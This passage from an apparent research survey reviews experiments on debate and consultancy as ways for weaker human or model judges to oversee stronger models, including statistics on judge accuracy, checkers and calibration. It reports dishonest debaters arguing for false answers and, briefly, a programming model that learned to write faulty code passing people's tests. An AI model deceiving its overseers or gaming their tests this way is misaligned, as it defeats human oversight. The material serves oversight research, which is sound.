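In about 60% of these cases with the 70B judge, the checker had rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute." The text said that the government had paid and mentioned no dispute. The checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed," so the honest debater appeared to be lying.

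In about 80% of the cases with the 8B judge, the checker was right and the judge drew a bad inference. The judge asked the checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and when the checker answered "yes," the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. A verified but irrelevant quotation could mislead a judge in the same way.

Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. If the 318 debates were independent, an increase from 1.9% to 8.8% or 9.4% would arise by chance at most about once in 10,000 tries. They are not fully independent, because three debates share each question. In the worst case, all three always have the same result and there are effectively only 106 observations, but both increases would still be significant at the usual 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.03 and 0.02). The 70B judge's increase with five queries and the 8B judge's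 with two each have a *p*-value of about 0.02 if the debates are independent. That is not strong evidence when there are six such comparisons, and neither increase would be significant in the worst case. The 8B judge's results with one and five queries are compatible with no change.

The perfect score with twenty queries is also weak evidence. A judge with a true error rate of 1.9% would get 39 debates in a row right almost half the time, so the result does not show that twenty queries are better than none. The improvement over two queries looks more solid, since a judge with a 9.4% error rate would have only about a 2% chance of getting all 39 right. But if the debates cover just 13 questions, with three debates on each, that chance could be as high as 28%. The experiment establishes only that a little checking can hurt, though it is plausible that a lot of checking helps.

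The results come from one author, one family of fairly weak models and a checker that makes mistakes. A better checker would remove much of the first kind of failure. Oddly, a judge with no evidence was right 98% of the time. The dishonest debaters may have argued badly, or the wording of the answers may have revealed which was correct. In the published example, the correct answer includes specific figures from the text, and the wrong one has none. The author did not report how well the judge did with only the question and the two answers, so there is no way to tell.

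The timing of the queries may matter as much as their number. The judge received an answer only after the debate had ended, so neither debater could object that the checker had misread the text or that the confirmed fact was irrelevant. In the published example, the debaters disagreed about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy, but both accepted that its iron production had eventually overtaken its earlier bronze production. The dishonest debater called the figure misleading because it ignored the cost, so checking the figure would not have helped the judge decide who was right. A better design would run the query before the last round, show the answer to both debaters and have the checker return the relevant passage along with its verdict.

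### Checks when there is nothing to quote

If the question is whether a program works, the judge can run it instead of reading quotations. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers. Its defender shows that it gives 5 for the pair 3 and 5, and 9 for the pair 2 and 9. Both results are genuine, but the program always returns the second number. The defender has selected the tests, much as a dishonest debater selects quotations, and an opponent can expose the fault by running the program on 5 and 3. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to write faulty code that passed people's tests because the tests didn't include the inputs that would have exposed the faults.

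A formal proof leaves less room for selection, because a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written in a formal language, rejects the proof if any step fails. But a valid proof can still mislead if it proves the wrong statement. Someone might ask for a proof that a program sorts lists and receive a valid proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. The judge therefore still has to decide whether the formal statement captures the original question, and an opponent can help by describing a case where the two differ.

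*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when a person has checked a claim enough. As in consultancy, there is only one expert, but the person gives no weight to its arguments alone. The person accepts the claim only after it has passed a series of checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and rejects it as soon as it fails one.

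Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person does so. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by *q̄*. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level δ, the person accepts the claim only once the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds however the model adapts its answers. But each extra check is another chance for a true claim to fail because the model answers poorly or the person makes a mistake.

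Zhang and colleagues give the example of a claim that a matrix **C** is the product of two others, **A** and **B**. The person picks a random list of zeros and ones, **t**, and checks whether **A**(**Bt**) equals **Ct**. If any entry of **C** is wrong, this exposes the error at least half the time, because at least one of the two possible values of the number in **t** that multiplies that entry makes the results differ. Five such checks would let a wrong product through at most once in 32 times if the person made no mistakes. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues assume, the risk is at most 3.3%, and the person accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but they assume that the person is more likely to make a mistake doing it, so the limit on the risk rises to 6.2%. When they halve the assumed difficulty of the full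 multiplication, that limit falls to 3.4%, so the advantage of the smaller checks depends on figures that nobody has measured.

The other main example, a conference schedule of ten sessions, works badly. The schedule has 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two places at once. If it violates one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of testing that one. A person who checks correctly at least 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of missing the violation below 5%, so going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

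The proposal has not yet been tested with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but the questioner could accept an answer without doing any prescribed check. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers without a revision and 25% of its correct ones. The simulations show that a weaker model can question a stronger one without learning which answers to trust, though they do not test the theorem.

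The guarantee also covers only the claim as formally stated. It assumes that the records used in the checks are correct, and someone must justify the values of *q* and *c* for each task. The value of *c* must hold even when the model gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. If the model revises and resubmits a rejected answer, the limit applies to each attempt separately, so the overall risk grows with each one.

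Questions about stories do not fit this scheme well, because there is no complete list of requirements to sample from. The nearest equivalent is to ask for random passages, as some of the New York judges did. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, or about 111 passages of the maximum length a debater could quote in a turn. If only one of those passages settles the question, ten random requests would find it about 9% of the time. An opponent who has read the story can go straight to that passage, but nobody can guarantee how likely they are to do so. The honest debaters in both error analyses often missed the passage they needed.

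## Accuracy when the judge cannot read the source

Debate did not help human judges in the first two experiments that tested it on *QuALITY* stories, both in 2022. It did help in later experiments, where judges could not see the story at all. The earlier experiments are still useful because they measured the value of quotations separately from the value of arguments, which the later experiments with human judges did not.

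### Two null results in 2022

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers did not reply to opposing arguments. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

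The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and access to the whole story. They saw the story alone, with the extracts, or with both the extracts and the arguments. Clicking an extract took them to its place in the story.

The extracts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

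Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other, so their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a group of 32 who had taken part in a pilot. They judged once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, with up to five minutes with the story each time. They could also abstain, and at first the payments made this the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. The table gives the results after the rebuttals.

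| Abstaining pays if less than | Judge sees | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Story and extracts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Story, extracts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Story and extracts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Story, extracts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was significant. Rebuttals also changed little, since judges who saw arguments under the 60% threshold were already right 72.8% of the time before reading rebuttals.

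Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and most of the rebuttals answered the other side. But they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, which gave the correct answer less of an advantage.

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once by hiding the story from judges, letting them ask questions and removing the limit on rounds. Hiding the story probably mattered most, since later debates also worked without questions from the judge, and Arnesen and colleagues found that they worked with only one turn.

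The baseline also changed. The 2022 experiment measured debate against the judgment of people who already had the story and its most relevant extracts, while the later experiments measured it against the judgment of people who had heard a single expert or nobody. A debate that only supplied good quotations would therefore show a benefit in the later experiments but not in the 2022 one.

### Debates between people in 2023

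Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. With people as the experts, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, they were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

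In debates between people, judges saw only about 970 characters of the story, or 3.5% of it, so they did not succeed by reconstructing the story from quotations.

The ten-point advantage for debate between people is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but its size is very uncertain. Judges made only about 24 mistakes in these debates and 25 in the consultancies, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. The GPT-4 results don't support debate, although GPT-4 was a weak debater and a poor liar. Neither of the two GPT-4 accuracy figures differs significantly from either of the human ones.

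The way the team collected the data adds to the uncertainty. Besides starting consultancies late, the team added GPT-4 only in July, and the participants changed over the summer. The team also ran several sessions on the same story, and sometimes on the same question, but the significance test treats every session as independent.

Michael and colleagues ran two checks. The first was whether verdicts on the same story or question tended to agree, since the sessions would then contain less information than their number suggests. They found little sign of such agreement. In debates between people, the variance in whether the judge was right was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall, and strong agreement would have made the within-question variance clearly lower. However, there were only about 1.5 debates per question, so most questions could not contribute to this check.

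The second check, which adjusted for differences between judges, left the result only just significant (*p* = 0.0487). Its estimates imply that a typical judge would be right in about 86% of debates and 75% of consultancies. The group of judges was small, and their skill clearly varied. Two judges got all 36 of their debates right, and every judge in the top half scored at least 90%.

### Debates between models in 2024

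Khan and colleagues avoided several of these problems. In their main human experiment, they ran debates and consultancies during the same four weeks, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert in both. They recruited 30 paid annotators and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. They did not select by accuracy, because that would have used the answer key to improve the result. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and received no feedback after their training.

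Human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. The difference was significant both when judges could ask questions (*p* = 0.048) and when they could not (*p* = 0.001). When a language model was the judge, accuracy was 76% in debates and 54% in consultancies.

With no expert, people scored 60% and models 48%. For people, adding one expert who lied half the time raised accuracy by 18 points, and replacing that expert with two debaters raised it by another 10. For models, the gains were 6 and 22 points, probably because model judges were much more inclined than people to believe a single expert, honest or not.

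The human study's 953 verdicts cover only 47 questions, with about 20 verdicts each, so an unusually easy or hard selection of questions could have shifted the results. This is less of a concern because Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments on other questions while developing the main one, with various prompts and versions of GPT-4. Across all eight experiments, human accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%, and people judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy every time the two were compared. The least reliable figure is still the 60% accuracy for unaided people, which comes from only 24 questions.

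### How much of the gap debate closes

An accuracy of 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the judge could have done with the text. Khan and colleagues use a measure called the performance gap recovered. It compares the improvement from a method with the improvement the judge would get from reading the text:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − accuracy unaided) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy unaided)

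A value of 0% means the method added nothing, and 100% means the judge did as well as if they had read the story. The model judge scored 92.5% with the text, so debate recovered (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the gap. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues report 60%.

The measure is harder to apply to people because neither study had human judges read the stories. The table uses 92.5% for them too. For Khan's human judges, this is the model's figure. For the New York judges, it is the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated by asking debaters how many questions had faulty answers. The two figures match by coincidence. The New York team also did not test unaided judges, but most of their judges started close to 50%.

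| Judges and experts | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the text | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 92.5% (borrowed) | 55% | 86% |
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 50% (assumed) | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimated) | 56% | 80% |

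The human percentages depend heavily on the assumed ceiling. Khan and colleagues suggest 89% as a lower bound for people who have read the story, and using that as the ceiling would raise the 86% in the table to 97%. If readers would get every question right, the 86% would instead fall to 70%.

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models in Khan's study. People recovered a larger share of the gap because they started with a smaller one, so the larger share does not mean that debate was more useful to them.

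Khan and colleagues found that as model judges became more capable, debate recovered more of the gap between their accuracy with and without the text, while consultancy recovered less. Stronger judges were more accurate than weaker ones when they had the text but hardly more accurate in consultancy, so the gap grew faster than accuracy in consultancy did.

### When to trust a verdict

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, a supervisor who uses debate to label data can discard the doubtful verdicts or get a second opinion on them. This requires judges to be calibrated, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

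Michael and colleagues grouped verdicts by confidence into bands ten percentage points wide and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band, was 11 points in debates between people and 16 or 17 in the other three settings. Judges of human debates tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time.

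Khan's human judges were generally underconfident in debates. In static debates, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Accuracy across all debates was 88%, so the remaining verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, even though the judges reported less than 75% confidence in them. These judges may seem better calibrated than the New York ones partly because they could not report more than 95% confidence, which limited how overconfident they could be.

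Khan and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident verdicts worked less well with model judges than with human judges. The models were overconfident, especially in consultancy, so their accuracy remained modest even on those verdicts. Debate still beat consultancy at every confidence threshold the researchers tried, for both human and model judges. A threshold that works for people should be tested on questions with known answers before it is applied to a model.

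In the 2022 experiments, Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold for abstaining from 60% to 75%. Among judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals, the share of wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%.

### Finding the evidence or judging it better

Debate could improve accuracy in these experiments by showing the judge relevant passages they would not otherwise see, or by helping them reason about the evidence. A supervisor who can already see the whole problem needs help only with the reasoning.

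Much of the evidence suggests that judges need help finding relevant passages. In 2022, extracts helped judges but arguments did not, and Khan's model judges likewise did best with quotations alone. The model judge also scored 92.5% with the full text, so it could usually reason well enough once it had the story.

However, the number of quotations cannot be the whole explanation. The New York judges made more mistakes in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more of the story. The difference seems to be that in debates, someone with an incentive to support the other answer chose some of the passages. This is still a way of finding evidence, but an ordinary search tool might not do it as well.

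Arnesen and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much the debate itself adds. Their judge scored 77% with debate and 72% when it heard each side separately, without comparing the two or hearing a rebuttal. If an unaided judge would score 50%, the total gain from debate is 27 points, and the judge gets 22 of them without comparison or rebuttal. Those 22 points cannot all be credited to quotations, because the consultants also made arguments, but they suggest that comparison and rebuttal contribute only a small part of the gain.

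That part may be larger on difficult questions. Arnesen and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for easier and harder questions.

| Method | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate was 3.7 points better than reading two consultants together on the harder questions, but almost no better on the easier ones. We would expect this if criticism from an opponent matters more when the evidence is difficult to interpret. But the overall averages imply that only about a third of the 433 questions were harder ones, so the 3.7-point difference amounts to roughly five questions and could easily be due to chance or to the debaters' different training.

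A more direct test would give the judge extracts chosen by software or by a person with no answer to defend, matching the total length of the quotations in a debate. If judges were just as accurate with these extracts, debate's advantage on *QuALITY* would come from searching the text. None of these studies included that comparison.

A method that only finds evidence would still be valuable, even though it would not help a judge follow a difficult proof. If a supervisor has no time to read a thousand pages of records, two opposing experts could pick out the relevant pages.

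### What newer models might change

The best-known results with hidden texts come from studies by Michael et al., Khan et al. and Kenton et al. in 2023 and 2024, which found that judges do worse in consultancy than in debate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* still relied on these studies for that finding in September 2026. The models in them were far weaker than current ones, both as debaters and as judges.

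With newer models, honest debaters, dishonest debaters and model judges would all be stronger, so it is hard to predict how the numbers would change. The results with human judges may remain valid for longer than those with model judges, because human judges have not changed, but both sets of results depend on how well the experts argue.

Researchers replicating the study with a current model as judge would first need to test that model on the questions alone, in case it remembers the stories from training. Khan's models scored 48% on this test, which suggests that memory was not a serious problem in 2024. If a newer model scored 80%, the researchers would need stories it had never seen.

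## Accuracy when the judge can see the whole problem

When the judge can see the whole problem, debaters have no hidden passage to reveal, so debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. This is a harder test, and it is closer to the situation of a supervisor who can read every line of a program and still not know whether it works.

Debaters can also do more harm when the judge can see the whole problem. Such a judge may already be right 85% of the time, and a persuasive case for the wrong answer can lower that figure, whereas a judge who starts at about 50% can hardly do worse. Debate therefore has to produce higher accuracy than both consultancy and the judge working alone.

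### Results by type of task

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the debater and the consultant. In three tasks, it could read an article that the judge could not. In five other text tasks, the judge could see everything the debater and consultant saw. These tasks covered common misconceptions, graduate-level science, mathematics, formal logic and a mix of college-level subjects. The last task used questions about images, which the judge could also see. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

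Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with the judge answering alone, the results were mixed:

- When the article was hidden, judges did better after a debate than without any help, but no better than when they could read the article.
- When nothing was hidden, debate gave a small advantage or none to judges that were somewhat weaker than the debaters.
- Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* interprets this as a sign that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large.

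The image task provides little evidence about weak judges, because the only judge that could read images, Gemini Pro 1.5, was as capable as the debaters.

With only 128 questions per task, small effects are hard to detect. If a judge is right 75% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for one task extends about 7.5 points either way. Pooling the five text tasks narrows that to about 3.4 points. Kenton and colleagues pooled tasks of the same type, so they would probably have noticed a gain as large as those in the hidden-text experiments, but they could have missed a gain of two or three points.

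The researchers acknowledge that a clear win over the unaided judge would have been strong evidence for debate, and that they did not find one. They remain optimistic, partly because the theory concerns debaters trained on the judge's verdicts, and theirs were not. They also suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models trained largely to answer questions directly. Training judges on debates, or using human judges, would test that explanation. Encouragingly, stronger debaters made judges more accurate across a range of tasks, though the effect was smaller than in earlier studies.

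### Checking programs and grid puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined when proposer-critic debate helps a judge assess a stronger model's answer. The problems were 976 programming-contest questions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. An answer counted as correct if it passed the tests or matched the target grid.

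The baseline was open consultancy, so forced lying cannot explain any advantage for debate.

The results are in macro-F1, a measure that penalizes a judge who approves everything. It starts with a separate F1 score for each kind of answer:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. In the score for correct answers, a hit is a correct answer that the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it approves, and a miss is a correct answer that it rejects. In the score for wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, and the first score's false alarms count as misses and vice versa.

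Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 score is 89% for correct answers (160/180) and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 44%. Averaging its accuracy on correct answers (100%) and on wrong answers (0%) would give a slightly higher score of 50%.

A second judge approves 72 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84%. Its F1 scores are 90% for correct answers and 60% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 75%. A large gain in macro-F1 can therefore come with a much smaller gain in accuracy.

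The table shows the five pairs of models, how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much macro-F1 changed when debate replaced consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
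| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers, which matter more for training, and by only 4 to 7 for correct ones. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input that made a program fail or an example grid that did not fit the proposed rule. This could show the judge where to look, even though the judge could already see the whole problem.

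The study also reports that false approvals fell by 7 to 10 points. This figure appears to be a percentage of all verdicts, because a drop of that size in the percentage of wrong answers approved could not have raised the F1 score by more than 20 points. If so, ordinary accuracy probably rose by closer to 10 points than 15.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better in consultancy. The researchers consider the smaller figure more reliable. They did not rerun the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains on those might shrink too.

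#### When a critic is useful

According to the study, debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two. The critic was only 0.7 points better than Qwen3-4B and slightly worse than gpt-oss-20B, and both judges did less checking of their own when a critic was present.

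Simpler measures do not explain why debate helped some judges and not others. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing. The gap in solving ability was almost the same for the larger Qwen pairing (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pairing (8.7 points), yet debate helped only the Qwen judge.

Still, with only five pairings, a measure that ranked them at random would put the three that benefited on top one time in ten. The researchers considered several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. The study also cannot show whether both conditions are necessary, because they always held or failed together. The researchers call the first condition a well-supported hypothesis. They recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a sample of problems with known answers before using debate, which is sensible whether or not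 the rule holds generally.

In the pairings with gains, judges who had seen a critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict directly. A judge is worth keeping because a critic might mislead, but these critics had no incentive to do so. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker model can use an honest critic's help, but it didn't test whether the model can resist being misled.

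Rebuttals did not improve accuracy. In the pairings with gains, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the openings. A single criticism therefore takes less computation and works just as well for labeling an answer. On the programming problems, running two independent consultants did not close the gap with debate, so a second consultant was no substitute for a critic there.

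### People with beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have opinions on the subject. They used claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

The researchers took the claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o screened the claims for qualities such as plausibility and realism, and the researchers then selected the final 121. They chose 68 participants, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones, from 650 candidates. The participants completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

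| Participants' views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for skeptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream group and 5 for skeptics. That difference arose because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the skeptics more accurate, so it does not show that debate works less well for skeptics.

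Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high first result to be followed by a more ordinary one, is unlikely to explain the improvement. The researchers selected people for their views and claims for their content, not for low scores. The judges' accuracy also started above 50%, so random changes of mind would have lowered it.

The debate judges might have improved just by thinking for longer, since each session took about 11 minutes. No group reconsidered the claims without a model's help, but the consultancies allow a rough check of the effect of extra time. When the consultant agreed with a judge who was wrong, 19% of these judges still switched to the right answer. When it agreed with a judge who was right, 10% switched to the wrong one. If the debate judges had changed their minds at those rates, their final accuracy would have been about 64%, compared with the observed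 70%. The check is imperfect because a consultant's agreement presumably discourages people from changing their minds.

Consultancy, the control condition, presents only one side. Based on the reported subgroups, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. At those rates, consultancy would be as accurate as debate if consultants were right about 70% of the time. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong, but the seven-point improvement over people's first answers does not.

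Debate also left people less overconfident than consultancy did. Their Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so people's confidence after a debate was only slightly more informative than that.

These judges could read the whole claim but did not have all the evidence. The debaters received reference sources and cited them, so some of the benefit may have come from new facts. Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges. On COVID-19 claims, model judges with personas resembling the participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for those without personas. Only model judges assessed claims about climate change, so the human results cover only COVID-19.

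### The Buenos Aires study

A team based largely at the University of Buenos Aires chose less familiar subjects for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the October 2026 study in which human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each topic had ten pairs of statements, with one true statement in each pair.

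Each participant first gave their view on the general topic, then chose which of two specific statements they thought was true. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. In one example, the question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then given up. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976, and the dishonest one replied that nobody could ban an aircraft that did not exist.

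Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Most of the net gain came from people with mistaken general beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Accuracy among people with correct general beliefs rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

#### Could the gain be an artifact?

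The starting accuracy of 41.3% looks like bad luck, since participants across all the human conditions averaged about 48%. Some improvement would therefore be likely even if the debates had no effect. A quarter of the 92 people changed their answer. If people who were right and people who were wrong had been equally likely to switch, accuracy would have risen to only 45.7%, so random switching accounts for about 4 of the 16 points. The rest of the gain came from people who were wrong switching much more often than people who were right.

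The final score is less impressive than the improvement. With only 92 people, 57.6% is not significantly better than guessing (*p* ≈ 0.17).

Members of two other groups also read a debate alone and answered again before taking part in a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups (324 people), it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This is a better estimate of the effect than the headline figure because the combined starting point is close to 50%, which leaves little room for regression to the mean. The final score is also clearly above chance.

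In the consultancy group, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Half of the consultants defended the false statement, so useful and harmful advice could have cancelled out. The one-sided advice did not help overall, but the study had no group that answered twice without advice, so we don't know how accuracy would have changed on its own.

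The questions raise another concern. The researchers wrote the statements without having specialists check them. In all ten topics, the correct general view is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress toward it, and the false view is that they have not or cannot. The honest debater could therefore often name a real aircraft, telescope or experiment, while the opponent had to deny that it existed or worked. Anything that made people more willing to believe in technological progress would also have raised their scores. A fairer set would include claimed breakthroughs that never happened.

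The choice of participants probably matters less. The team recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Where necessary, it also removed people at random to balance correct and mistaken general beliefs. None of these steps selects people for wrong answers to the specific question. But the attention check came after the debate, so the results describe people who had read it reasonably carefully.

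#### What model judges did

Model judges usually knew the facts already. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no belief to adopt.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

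Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant. GPT-5.2 improved, so the title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgments is too broad. The losses are more worrying because they show that a debate can lead a judge to abandon a correct answer.

The researchers also instructed judges to adopt a correct or mistaken view of the general topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but it made no significant difference for the other three proprietary models. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate slightly raised accuracy among judges told to hold the correct view and slightly lowered it among those told to hold the mistaken one, but neither change was significant. A model told to adopt a belief is a poor substitute for a person who holds it. These judges were also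 told to revise the belief if the debate gave them good reason to, which conflicts with the instruction to hold it, and a model could favor either instruction.

Combining human verdicts improved accuracy more than group discussion did. Afterward, the team sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. People who discussed the question in a group became more confident, but their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

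### Asking the models to resolve their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that the experts try to agree before the judge decides. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict and assesses which answer has the stronger case on each. Each model can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge approves or overrides the result.

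The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of a pair of models was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
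| Always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

The comparison with debate is less impressive than it looks, because debate did no better than chance. Exactly one of the two models was right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. The unaided judge's 19.6% is also a misleading baseline, because the judge had to choose from the full list of options instead of two.

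Disagreement resolution scored slightly below a policy of always trusting the stronger model, but that policy requires knowing which model is stronger. The researchers also ran a balanced version in which each model was right about half the time, so always following one model would have scored about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations of models and datasets in this version, disagreement resolution scored about 59% and debate 42%. Disagreement resolution therefore did more than transfer the stronger model's answers to the weaker one.

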